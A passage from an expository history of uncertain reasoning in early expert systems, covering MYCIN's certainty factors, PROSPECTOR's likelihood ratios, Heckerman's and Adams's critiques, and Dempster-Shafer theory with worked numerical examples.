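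The team could follow this advice only in part. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, their best protection against missing or mistaken data was redundancy: several overlapping lines of evidence for the same conclusion. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so the program can use one if the other is missing. When both are present, it may count much the same evidence twice. The chapter acknowledges that this redundancy conflicts with the independence assumptions of the CF model. The rule writers grouped related findings where they could and set the numbers on the remaining rules as a compromise between cases with all the data and cases with only some. The chapter calls this solution "not entirely satisfactory".

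Heckerman (1985) later showed in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that the model assumes the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The network of rules must also form a tree, so one finding cannot reach the same conclusion by two routes. He judged that practical applications rarely meet these conditions. MYCIN did not meet them either, but it still matched Stanford's specialists in the trial, most likely because it seldom had to combine many rules and could choose drugs that covered several possibilities. Breaking the same assumptions could do more harm in a program for another field, with longer chains of reasoning or a single answer to find.

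### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN never entered routine use. By late 1978, before the trial was published, the team had stopped developing it and kept it running only for demonstrations and student projects. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, explains that the team could have tested it on the wards with little extra work but expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons".

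A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, which had no link to MYCIN's. The program ran on a shared research machine, and when that machine was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Doctors could not enter a fact they knew to be important until the program prompted them for it. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and saw no need for help, although studies had found that they often chose badly.

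The project also had internal problems. Stanton Axline and Yu, two of its medical experts, were leaving Stanford while the program still lacked rules for many kinds of infection. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, and after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer science work received new funding. The researchers had also found weaknesses in MYCIN's design that they preferred to fix in a new program. Within five years MYCIN's knowledge of drugs was badly out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

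Neither chapter blames certainty factors. Both come from the group that invented them and might have been reluctant to do so, but *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that the theoretical justification for the numbers was flawed. It also calls the team naive for believing that the world would adopt any program that solved an important problem well. Shortliffe still rejected that belief decades later. In *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI*, he called it "short-sighted" to test only the quality of a medical program's decisions.

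The group's next medical program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy. Its designers began by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. They made the program's screen look like the paper form doctors already filled in, and a session took five to seven minutes. Doctors in the clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. To have it working soon, the designers had avoided several unsolved theoretical problems, including inexact reasoning.

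## 1976–1990: PROSPECTOR and the independence assumptions hidden in rules

The builders of PROSPECTOR, SRI International's mineral exploration program, lacked adequate statistical samples, as MYCIN's team had, but they kept Bayes' theorem. They had to rely on geologists' judgment instead of data. In *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) explained how a program could treat such judgments as probabilities. They focused particularly on how to handle the contradictions that usually arise among the probabilities people supply.

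### Two ratios for each rule

A PROSPECTOR rule has two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence E is present and one for when it is absent:

LS = P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

LN = P(not E given H) / P(not E given not H).

*Using Degree of Sufficiency and Necessity (PROSPECTOR)* explains the names LS and LN. A very high LS means the evidence is nearly sufficient to establish the hypothesis H, and a very low LN means the evidence is nearly necessary for H.

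Suppose a certain kind of altered rock appears at the surface above 80 percent of deposits and at 10 percent of sites without a deposit. LS is then 8, and LN is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. If a geologist gives a site a probability of 0.1 before looking, the odds are 1 to 9. Finding the altered rock raises the odds to 8 to 9 and the probability to 0.47, while not finding it lowers the probability to 0.024.

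Often the geologist can't be sure whether the rock counts as altered. PROSPECTOR then interpolates between the two results. If the geologist puts the probability of altered rock at 0.6, the program calculates

0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.024 = 0.29.

The uncertain observation multiplies the odds by about 3.7 instead of the full 8. PROSPECTOR multiplies this factor by the factors from its other rules for the same hypothesis, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent.

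### When an expert's numbers conflict

The figures in this example already determine how common altered rock is. One site in ten has a deposit, and altered rock occurs at 80 percent of those sites and 10 percent of the rest, so its overall probability is 0.17. But PROSPECTOR's experts had to supply that probability separately, and a geologist might well estimate it at 0.4.

Before anyone has visited the site, the probability of altered rock is 0.4, and the interpolation gives a probability of 0.20 for a deposit instead of the geologist's 0.1. If a discouraging field report then lowers the probability of altered rock to 0.3, the formula gives 0.16, so the report has raised the probability of a deposit above the geologist's starting figure.

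PROSPECTOR kept all of the geologist's numbers and connected them with two straight segments of different slopes. As the probability of altered rock rises from 0 to 0.4, the probability of a deposit rises from 0.024 to 0.1, and as the first rises from 0.4 to 1, the second rises from 0.1 to 0.47. The discouraging report now lowers the probability of a deposit to 0.08, as it should. But in probability theory all these points lie on one straight line, so the program no longer followed Bayes' theorem exactly. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* calls the result a "non-Bayesian updating scheme" and reports that PROSPECTOR's experts often gave inconsistent starting probabilities.

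The two ratios can also conflict. A geologist may consider a sign encouraging when present but uninformative when absent, and so give it, say, an LS of 8 and an LN of 1. No set of probabilities can produce that pair, because a sign that is more common where there is ore must be absent more often where there is none. With an LS of 8, LN can come close to 1 only when the sign is rare. If a sign is found at 8 percent of deposits and 1 percent of other sites, for example, LS is 8 and LN is 0.93.

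MYCIN made this assumption in every rule, because a rule with a false premise had no effect on its conclusion. Heckerman's paper illustrates the resulting error with a small set of rules about personality. Taking solo backpacking trips is evidence against being an extrovert (−0.5), and being an extrovert is evidence for doing social work (0.4). Given only that someone backpacks alone, MYCIN's formula leaves the value for social work at 0. If not being an extrovert counts against social work as strongly as being one counts for it, the value should be −0.2.

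### What PROSPECTOR found

SRI intended PROSPECTOR for geologists in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site. *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation* (Gaschnig, 1980) describes a pilot study in which the program estimated how favorable several test regions were for uranium. In a check before the study, the program's conclusions agreed very closely with those of the designer of its uranium model. This showed that the program reproduced the designer's judgment, but the designer could have been wrong about where the uranium was.

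Comparisons with known ore bodies are more informative. In *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration* (Hollister, 1983), PROSPECTOR received only surface data from Island Copper, a deposit in British Columbia, and correctly indicated where the richest primary ore lay. It did the same for the other deposits Hollister tried. All these sites had ore, so the comparisons could not show how often the program would recommend drilling in barren ground.

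PROSPECTOR's best-known success was at Mount Tolman in Washington State. SRI's summary of *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) credits the program with predicting a previously unknown molybdenum deposit there. Such a prediction is better evidence than agreement with a designer or an existing map. But it is a single case, and a mining company would also want to know how many of the program's favorable predictions had failed.

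None of these results isolates the effect of the formula. A good model of how deposits form might have led to the same sites with cruder arithmetic, just as MYCIN usually chose the same drugs after Clancey and Cooper rounded its numbers. *Prospector II* (1994), a US Geological Survey report, describes PROSPECTOR's successor as a tool for assessing the mineral resources of whole regions.

### Adams's analysis of certainty factors

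Shortliffe and Buchanan had offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory, but Adams showed in 1976 that a substantial part of their model could be derived from probability theory by assuming independence. For example, they had proposed MYCIN's formula x + y − xy on intuitive grounds to combine the support that two findings give a hypothesis. If the findings are independent, the doubt remaining after both is (1 − x)(1 − y), and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

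Programs like de Dombal's assume that findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Adams's derivation also requires them to be independent in the population as a whole, but two signs of the same disease almost never are.

This limits the numbers a specialist can consistently give. Suppose a disease has a starting probability of 1 in 11, and one finding has a measure of belief of 0.7. That finding raises the probability eightfold, to 8 in 11. Under Adams's assumptions, the effects of separate findings on the probability multiply, so a second finding can raise it by a factor of at most 11/8, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The second measure of belief must therefore be below 0.04. If one finding proves the disease, no other independent finding can have any diagnostic value. MYCIN's specialists chose their numbers without any such limit, and Adams noted that Shortliffe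 and Buchanan had not mentioned it.

The model departed from probability theory when it subtracted disbelief from belief to get a certainty factor, and Adams showed that the result could put hypotheses in the wrong order. In his example, a body of evidence supports two hypotheses:

| | Probability before | Probability after | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

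Hypothesis 1 is still more probable, but its certainty factor is lower because the evidence removed only half of the doubt about it, which was already small. MYCIN used certainty factors to choose which hypotheses to act on, and for that purpose the final probability matters more than the size of the change. Adams pointed out that the problem would not arise if all hypotheses were equally probable at the start.

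Adams also could find no natural assumptions that justified the way MYCIN multiplied values along a chain of rules. To score two hypotheses joined by "and", MYCIN took the lower of their values, which fails when the hypotheses exclude each other. A single organism cannot be both a streptococcus and a staphylococcus, but if each has some support, the formula gives their combination a positive value. Adams did not think that MYCIN relied much on this method.

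Van der Gaag (1988) reached a similarly mixed verdict in a longer formal analysis, *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*. Only some parts of the model were consistent with the probabilistic basis its inventors had suggested.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

In 1985, Heckerman, then in Stanford's Medical Computer Science Group, began with a flaw in the original definition of certainty factors (CFs), which let the same evidence produce different beliefs depending on the order in which it arrived. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and a doctor learns of one finding with a CF of 0.7 and another with a CF of −0.5. Under the definition, the favorable finding removes 0.7 of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82, and the unfavorable one then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

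MYCIN's combining function gives 0.4 in either order, so the definition and the function could not be describing the same quantity. Heckerman discarded the definition and kept the properties that the Stanford team had wanted: the order of the evidence should not matter, a value of 0 should change nothing, equal values for and against should cancel, and a rule's strength should be the same whatever else is known. He proved that any measure with these properties must be a rescaled likelihood ratio.

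For MYCIN's function, the scale is

CF = (L − 1) / L when the likelihood ratio L is at least 1,

CF = L − 1 when L is less than 1.

A ratio of 2 becomes a CF of 0.5, and a ratio of 10 becomes 0.9. MYCIN combines these into 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two ratios to get 20, which gives a CF of 19/20, also 0.95. The two calculations always agree because 1 minus the CF is 1 divided by the ratio, so multiplying those remainders, as MYCIN's formula does, is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

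Van Melle's revision of the formula also brought MYCIN into line with Bayes' theorem for conflicting evidence. Ratios of 10 and 0.5 multiply to 5, which corresponds to a CF of 0.8. The revised formula gives the same result, (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, whereas the original subtraction gave 0.4.

PROSPECTOR and MYCIN therefore combined pieces of evidence in essentially the same way. Duda had already noticed a strong similarity between the two methods. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* reports an earlier finding that, under certain independence assumptions, both methods rank hypotheses in the same order. The underlying idea was much older than either program. In 1878, the philosopher Charles Peirce described the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the "weight of evidence" and pointed out that such weights can be added.

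The agreement holds only for rules that bear directly on the same hypothesis. For chains of rules, Heckerman found in 1985 that MYCIN's formula could differ considerably from the probabilistic one and had no probabilistic interpretation. His later review, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, describes the formula more favorably, as a close approximation.

This reinterpretation also changed what the numbers on the rules meant. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished a change in belief from the belief that results. MYCIN's specialists had answered questions such as "how strongly do you believe" the conclusion, and their numbers roughly represented the final probability. Suppose the probability of streptococcus is 0.1 before the findings, and a specialist thinks the findings raise it to 0.7. The likelihood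 ratio is then 21, and the matching CF is 0.95. If the specialist enters 0.7 as the CF instead, the ratio is 3.3, and the probability rises to only 0.27.

Heckerman proposed a more precise question, in which the engineer asks the specialist to imagine that the hypothesis starts with even odds and then to give its probability after the finding. An answer of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, means the likelihood ratio is 9.

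In a later review, Heckerman adds that rules like MYCIN's make specialists estimate how strongly a symptom points to a disease, when doctors find it easier to judge how often the disease causes the symptom. The frequency of a symptom among people with a disease is also fairly stable, whereas how strongly the symptom points to the disease depends on how common that disease and other possible causes are. Two estimates of the easier kind are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

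### Three or more rival hypotheses

Heckerman's result holds only if the rules form a tree and the evidence is conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With three or more rival hypotheses, the evidence can almost never be conditionally independent when the hypothesis is false.

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), Heckerman and Horvitz demonstrated this with three urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, another only white balls, and the third only black. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again from the same urn. For any given urn, the draws are independent. The hypothesis is that the urn is the mixed one.

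If the first ball is black, it is no evidence for or against the mixed urn. The chance of black is one half if the urn is mixed and one half if it is one of the other two, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the CF is 0. But if the first ball is white and the second is black, the white ball rules out the all-black urn and the black ball rules out the all-white urn, so the urn must be mixed. The CF for the black ball is now 1. An engineer writing the rule "if the ball is black, then the urn is mixed" would need a CF of 0 when the black ball is drawn first and 1 when it follows a white ball.

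Szolovits's point about "not D" applies here because "not mixed" covers two urns, and each draw changes how likely each of them is. PROSPECTOR's fixed likelihood ratios have the same weakness. Heckerman and Horvitz cite R. Johnson's proof that the required independence is incompatible with repeated updating whenever there are more than two exclusive possibilities.

"Idiot Bayes" avoids the problem because a program like de Dombal's stores the probability of each symptom for each disease separately, so it never needs a figure for "not appendicitis". Shortliffe and Buchanan had devised certainty factors partly to escape the unreasonable assumptions of Idiot Bayes, but Heckerman's review concludes that certainty factors required stronger ones. For example, if an air-defense system identifies planes by their speed, size and heat plume, the evidence might satisfy the assumptions of Idiot Bayes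 for every type of aircraft and still violate those of the certainty-factor model.

### The burglar alarm and the earthquake

Clancey's umbrella example had already shown in 1976 that rules with numbers might not be modular. Heckerman and Horvitz explained why people expected them to be. An engineer can always add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, which Heckerman and Horvitz called syntactic modularity. Semantic modularity means that each rule also remains true when the others change. Logical rules have both properties. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, whatever else is known about them and however anyone learned that they were parallel. Designers of expert systems expected the same of uncertain rules, which usually lack semantic modularity.

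A story by Kim and Pearl shows one way in which it fails. Mr. Holmes is at work when a neighbor phones to say that the burglar alarm at his house is ringing. Heckerman's version has two callers: Dr. Watson, who likes practical jokes, and the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons. The rules are:

- if Watson calls, the alarm has sounded (0.5);
- if Gibbons calls, the alarm has sounded (0.9);
- if the alarm has sounded, there has been a burglary (0.99).

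MYCIN's formulas give 0.95 for the alarm and 0.94 for a burglary. So far the rules work well. The calls are related because both neighbors heard the same alarm, and the rules account for this by including the alarm as a separate step. A program that linked each call directly to burglary would give a misleading result.

Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. The engineer adds two more rules, which seem just as reasonable:

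- if the radio reports an earthquake, there has been an earthquake (0.9998);
- if there has been an earthquake, the alarm has sounded (0.95).

The news should make Holmes worry less about a burglary, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Researchers call this fall in belief "explaining away". In the rule-based program, the news instead strengthens the belief that the alarm sounded, which raises the belief in a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. Even if neither neighbor had called, the radio report alone would have given burglary a value of 0.94.

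A rule may use belief in the alarm to raise belief in a burglary when that belief comes from the neighbors' calls, but not when it comes from the earthquake. MYCIN's rules cannot make this distinction because the program stores only a number for the alarm, which does not record where the belief came from. According to Heckerman, the error arises because chaining the rules treats earthquake and burglary as conditionally independent given the alarm. This assumption is false because, once the alarm has sounded, evidence for one is evidence against the other.

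Adding a rule that an earthquake is evidence against burglary, with a strength of −0.7, does not fix the error. Given both calls and the radio report, the program still gives burglary about 0.96, higher than before Holmes turned on the radio. A stronger negative value would lower that figure but make a different error worse. If the alarm had not sounded, news of an earthquake should not affect Holmes's belief in a burglary, but the new rule would lower it.

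A correct set of rules would need a separate entry for every combination of the two calls and the radio report. Three observations require eight entries, and each further observation doubles the number.

The same difficulty arises whenever one effect has several possible causes, as is normal in diagnosis. If a car will not start, its battery may be dead or its tank empty. A dead radio suggests that the battery is dead and so makes an empty tank less likely, even though the radio has no connection to the fuel supply.

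### Several reports from one source

In Heckerman's other example, radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands of people died in the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Someone who hears all three reports becomes much more confident that the claim is true, but should become less confident on learning that they all came from the same telephone interview.

Suppose each of the three reports has a CF of 0.6. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.94, which is reasonable if three journalists investigated separately. If they all repeated one interview, the three reports provide little more evidence than one, and the figure should be near 0.6, but the program still calculates 0.94. It makes the opposite error with evidence that tends not to occur together, giving it too little weight.

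Shortliffe's requirement that engineers group dependent evidence into one rule would help if they knew about the dependence in advance. An engineer who knew of the interview could add it as an intermediate step, just as the alarm connects the neighbors' calls to the burglary. But engineers must write the rules beforehand, and the relation between news reports changes from one story to the next. A medical team has an easier task because fever and a high white cell count are related in much the same way from patient to patient.

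### Why MYCIN worked anyway

The critics accepted that MYCIN gave good advice, although it did not meet several of Heckerman's conditions. It chose among far more than two organisms, and its specialists had supplied numbers that were not clearly defined.

In 1976, three years before the blinded trial, Adams thought the model probably escaped its theoretical difficulties because "the chains of reasoning are short and the hypotheses simple". Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment later gave this view some support. Heckerman cited the same experiment when he suggested that MYCIN's performance might not depend on careful treatment of uncertainty.

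Neither explanation justified using the same formulas everywhere. Adams expected that in many other fields the model "could not enjoy comparable success", though he did not test it in any of them. Certainty factors still spread widely, partly because they were easy to compute, as van der Gaag noted. A company that bought a shell with these formulas built in might use it to diagnose machines with many interacting faults, conditions quite unlike MYCIN's.

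Shortliffe joined the critics in the 1992 paper he wrote with Heckerman. In 1985, Heckerman had proposed an experiment that would have measured how much the faults of the certainty-factor model mattered. It would have systematically violated the model's conditions in other programs that used certainty factors and measured how far their performance fell.

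## 1976–1988: Dempster–Shafer theory

A doctor may be fairly sure that an infection comes from the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, without knowing which member is responsible, and that is often enough to choose a treatment. MYCIN had no good way to record such a judgment. Its rules listed individual organisms, each with its own certainty factor (CF), and Gordon and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, admitted that these numbers were based "more on guesswork than on solid data". A program using Bayes' theorem might divide the probability equally among the members of the family, but it would do the same if the doctor knew that all of them were equally common. Gordon and Shortliffe proposed using Dempster–Shafer theory, which could assign belief to the family as a whole without dividing it among the members.

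The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the main ideas in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer, then at Princeton, simplified and extended them in a 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that hardly anyone else took up the theory until August 1981, when three groups of California researchers each recommended it in a paper at an AI conference in Vancouver. All three had heard of the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student who had toured the California laboratories looking for a job.

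### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. In Gordon and Shortliffe's simplified example, a patient has cholestatic jaundice with four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. The first two are inside the liver and the other two are outside it.

A mass function, m, divides a total of 1 among sets of hypotheses. It can give mass to a single disease, to two or three together, or to all four, but never to the empty set. Mass on a set belongs to the set as a whole. In *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, one of the Vancouver papers, Barnett (1981) suggests picturing this mass as confined to the set but free to move within it. Mass on all four diseases is uncommitted, because one of them must be true anyway.

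A burglary example in Liu and Yager's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* shows where such numbers might come from. A witness says she saw a big person near the bank, and of the three suspects, Tony, Smith and Dick, only Tony and Dick are big. If her eyesight makes her report 60 percent reliable, the set {Tony, Dick} gets a mass of 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to the set of all three suspects rather than to Smith, because an unreliable report is no evidence that Smith did it.

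Two further quantities follow from the masses. Belief in a set A is the total mass that must lie inside it:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A.

Plausibility is the total mass that could lie inside it, which is everything not committed to the opposite:

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

After the witness's report, belief in Tony's guilt is 0 and its plausibility is 1. For Smith the two numbers are 0 and 0.4.

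The gap between belief and plausibility distinguishes ignorance from even odds. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads and tails a mass of 0.5 each, so the belief and plausibility of heads are both 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives the whole mass to the set {heads, tails}, so the belief in heads is 0 and its plausibility is 1. In ordinary probability theory, the two quantities are always equal.

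But a range from 0 to 1 is not enough to decide how to bet or which drug to prescribe. Shafer's book dealt only with judging evidence. In 1982 he wrote a paper on making decisions with the theory, but it remained unpublished for more than thirty years.

### Combining three observations

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions. For every pair of sets, one from each function, it multiplies the two masses and gives the product to the hypotheses the sets have in common. Some pairs may have nothing in common. The total of their products, K, measures the conflict between the two pieces of evidence. The rule discards this amount and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again:

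m(A) = (sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose common part is A) / (1 − K).

In the jaundice example, the first observation supports a cause inside the liver with a strength of 0.6. It gives 0.6 to {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and 0.4 to all four causes. The second is evidence against hepatitis with a strength of 0.7, so it gives 0.7 to {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} and 0.3 to all four. The rule produces four masses:

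- cirrhosis: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- {hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- all four causes: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Cirrhosis gets 0.42 because it is the only cause inside the liver other than hepatitis, although neither observation was specific to cirrhosis. Every pair of sets overlaps, so K is 0.

The third observation supports hepatitis with a strength of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. This time there is conflict.

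| Set after two observations | Mass | Multiplied by 0.8 for hepatitis | Multiplied by 0.2 for all four causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 | 0.336, conflict | 0.084 to cirrhosis |
| Hepatitis, cirrhosis | 0.18 | 0.144 to hepatitis | 0.036 to hepatitis, cirrhosis |
| Cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer | 0.28 | 0.224, conflict | 0.056 to cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer |
| All four causes | 0.12 | 0.096 to hepatitis | 0.024 to all four causes |

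The conflicting mass is 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56, so the rule divides each remaining mass by 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. Hepatitis gets (0.144 + 0.096) / 0.44 = 0.545. Cirrhosis gets 0.191, {hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.082, {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.127, and all four causes 0.055.

Belief in hepatitis is therefore 0.545. Belief in "not hepatitis" is 0.191 + 0.127 = 0.318, so the plausibility of hepatitis is about 0.68. The third observation has lowered belief in "not hepatitis" from 0.70 to 0.318. *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* shows that a belief can fall only when new evidence conflicts with the old.

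### Where the answers differ from MYCIN's

Given evidence of 0.8 for hepatitis and 0.7 against it, MYCIN's revised formula gives (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.545 and a plausibility of 0.68 for the same evidence. The observation about the liver would leave both values unchanged but raise belief in a cause inside the liver from 0.545 to 0.82.

This is a weakness as well as a strength of the theory. In probability theory, a finding that favors hepatitis and cirrhosis equally over the other two causes would normally make both hepatitis and cirrhosis more probable. Under Dempster's rule, the finding supports the pair without raising belief in hepatitis itself.

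MYCIN's single number also hides conflicting evidence. If the evidence for hepatitis and the evidence against it each have a strength of 0.8, the CF is 0, the same as with no evidence. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.44 to each side and leaves 0.11 uncommitted. Gordon and Shortliffe preferred this result because it distinguishes strong evidence on both sides from no evidence.

The two methods also treat rival hypotheses differently. In another of Gordon and Shortliffe's examples, eight rules bear on three organisms, one of which must be the cause. Two rules support streptococcus, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.3. The other six bear on *Pseudomonas* and staphylococcus, and the evidence against each is stronger than the evidence for it. MYCIN's formula gives streptococcus 0.58, combining only the two rules that support it, because evidence against one organism has no effect on the others.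 Dempster's rule also takes the evidence against the other two organisms into account, which raises belief in streptococcus to 0.70.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, a Berkeley researcher known for his theory of fuzzy sets, criticized the step that discards conflict. In his best-known example, two doctors examine a patient and agree that the diagnosis is meningitis, concussion or a brain tumor. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumor 0.01, while the second gives concussion 0.99 and a tumor 0.01.

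The two main diagnoses conflict with each other and with the tumor, so K is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The only remaining product is the one for the tumor, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule divides this by 1 − 0.9999, which is also 0.0001. This gives the tumor a mass of 1, which means certainty, even though both doctors thought a tumor very unlikely.

The answer would still be 1 if each doctor had given the tumor 0.3 or one in a million. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this insensitivity to the exact numbers as more surprising and harder to accept than the original result.

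The usual reply is that the example misuses the rule. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) points out that Dempster's rule assumes reliable sources. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no mass, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If neither can be wrong, a tumor is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely each thought it. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if the three diagnoses start out equally probable and the doctors' evidence is independent, since multiplying the doctors' probabilities also makes the tumor certain.

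An analyst who doubts the doctors should therefore discount their reports before combining them, a method Shafer had included in his book. To treat a doctor as 90 percent reliable, the analyst multiplies each of the doctor's masses by 0.9 and moves the remaining 0.1 to the full list. If the analyst discounts both doctors this way, Dempster's rule gives 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor, with 0.05 uncommitted. Even if the analyst treats them as 99 percent reliable, the tumor gets only about 0.015.

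Discounting answers Zadeh's example well, but only if someone remembers to do it. If a program skips the step, the user gets no warning, because the rescaled masses don't show whether the conflict was 0.01 or 0.9999. Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who had applied the theory to medical diagnosis, preferred not to rescale. His version leaves the conflict on the empty set, where a user can see it. The conflict may mean that the true answer is missing from the list. For Zadeh's patient, the tumor would get 0.0001 and the empty set 0.9999.

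Another defender, Haenni, argued that the example was misleading, and one of his solutions dropped the assumption that the three diseases are mutually exclusive. *DSmT*, a work by critics of the rule, objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it, and that the same masses could describe hypotheses known to be mutually exclusive. The objection is weaker against discounting, which works whether or not the hypotheses are exclusive.

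Shafer published general replies to his critics in 1990 and 1992. He regarded both Dempster–Shafer theory and Bayesian probability as ways of building an argument, which might or might not be persuasive in a particular case. He had never claimed that Dempster–Shafer theory was the only rational way to reason.

In the 1980s Zadeh and Ralescu, in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, called the validity of the rescaling "open to question", and Zadeh then conjectured that some bodies of evidence could not be combined at all. Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied that the conjecture depended on how Zadeh had modeled the theory, and offered a different model in which the conjecture did not limit Dempster's rule. The argument continues in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025), which uses the two doctors to argue for possibility theory,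 a related calculus that assesses each hypothesis separately on each doctor's report and leaves the tumor at 0.01.

Zadeh's example was a weaker objection to a program with rules like MYCIN's. A rule that supports meningitis with a strength of 0.99 assigns the remaining 0.01 to the full list of possible diagnoses, not to a tumor. If a second rule supports concussion equally strongly, Dempster's rule gives each diagnosis a belief of about 0.50 and the tumor none. Zadeh's result requires sources that commit all their belief to specific diagnoses, so that each completely excludes the one the other favors.

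### The cost of using sets

A list of n hypotheses has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty set. Four possible causes of jaundice have 16 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Combining two mass functions that each used a million sets would take about a trillion multiplications. A single rule uses only two sets, the one it supports and the full list, but each new rule can double the number of products. Barnett concluded that a direct implementation of the theory was not feasible because its running time grew exponentially.

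This gets much worse when patients can have several diseases at once, because the theory requires hypotheses to be mutually exclusive. One solution is to make every combination of diseases a separate hypothesis. Gordon and Shortliffe estimated that the medical program Internist covered about 600 diseases, which would give 2 to the power of 600 hypotheses, a number with 181 digits. The number of subsets would be 2 to the power of that number. They called the implications "harrowing" and suggested dividing the diseases into smaller, mutually exclusive sets, so that the diseases within each set exclude one another.

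Barnett found a faster way to combine evidence when each piece confirms or denies a single hypothesis. For each hypothesis, the program combines all the evidence in favor, separately combines all the evidence against, and then combines the two results. It then uses one formula to work out how the hypotheses affect each other. With this method, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

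Barnett thought the theory did not suit MYCIN because more than one of MYCIN's hypotheses could be true at once. Gordon and Shortliffe replied that he had misunderstood the program, which treated a second infecting organism as a separate problem with its own list of hypotheses. Most of MYCIN's rules were of the kind Barnett's method required, and their certainty factors could serve as masses unchanged.

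But his shortcut excluded the evidence that had made the theory attractive. It could not use the first jaundice observation, which supports a pair of diseases, or a rule that supports the Enterobacteriaceae as a family. Gordon and Shortliffe acknowledged that restructuring MYCIN's knowledge around such groups would make the computation grow exponentially again.

In 1985 they published a compromise that allowed only sets forming a tree. For jaundice, the tree has the full list at the top, the causes inside and outside the liver below it, and the four diseases at the bottom. It contains seven sets instead of fifteen. Evidence against hepatitis is still awkward to represent, because the set of the other three diseases is not in the tree. Their method gave only approximate results, but when Shafer read a draft in 1984, he saw that an exact calculation was possible. He and Roger Logan, a graduate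 student, had worked it out by mid-1985 and published it in 1987. By then the amount of computation was manageable for problems that fit a tree.

### Evidence from the same source

None of these methods dealt with double counting. Dempster's rule requires, in Shafer's words, "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". When two rules support the same hypothesis, Dempster's rule reduces to MYCIN's formula, so it counts shared evidence twice, as MYCIN did. Barnett traced that formula to Jakob Bernoulli's work of about 1713.

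Critics also complained that the theory did not define independence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld wrote that Bayesian theory at least "provides the machinery for deciding" whether data are independent. Shafer answered that someone using Bayes' theorem also has to judge from knowledge of the case whether the machinery applies. He was right that a formula cannot establish independence by itself. But an engineer using probability theory can write down a dependence and calculate with it, whereas a user of Dempster's rule first has to rearrange the evidence into independent parts.

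Shafer thought this was mainly a matter of describing the possibilities in enough detail. Suppose one clue suggests that a burglar was an insider and another that he was tall, perhaps because he reached a high shelf. If an insider could have used a stool, what the second clue shows about his height depends on whether he was an insider, so the list of hypotheses has to include whether a stool was available. In 1984 Shafer submitted a paper to the main American AI conference showing by example how to sort dependent evidence into independent items. The conference rejected it, and it did not appear in a journal until 2016. The method makes the list of hypotheses longer, and each added hypothesis doubles the number of subsets.

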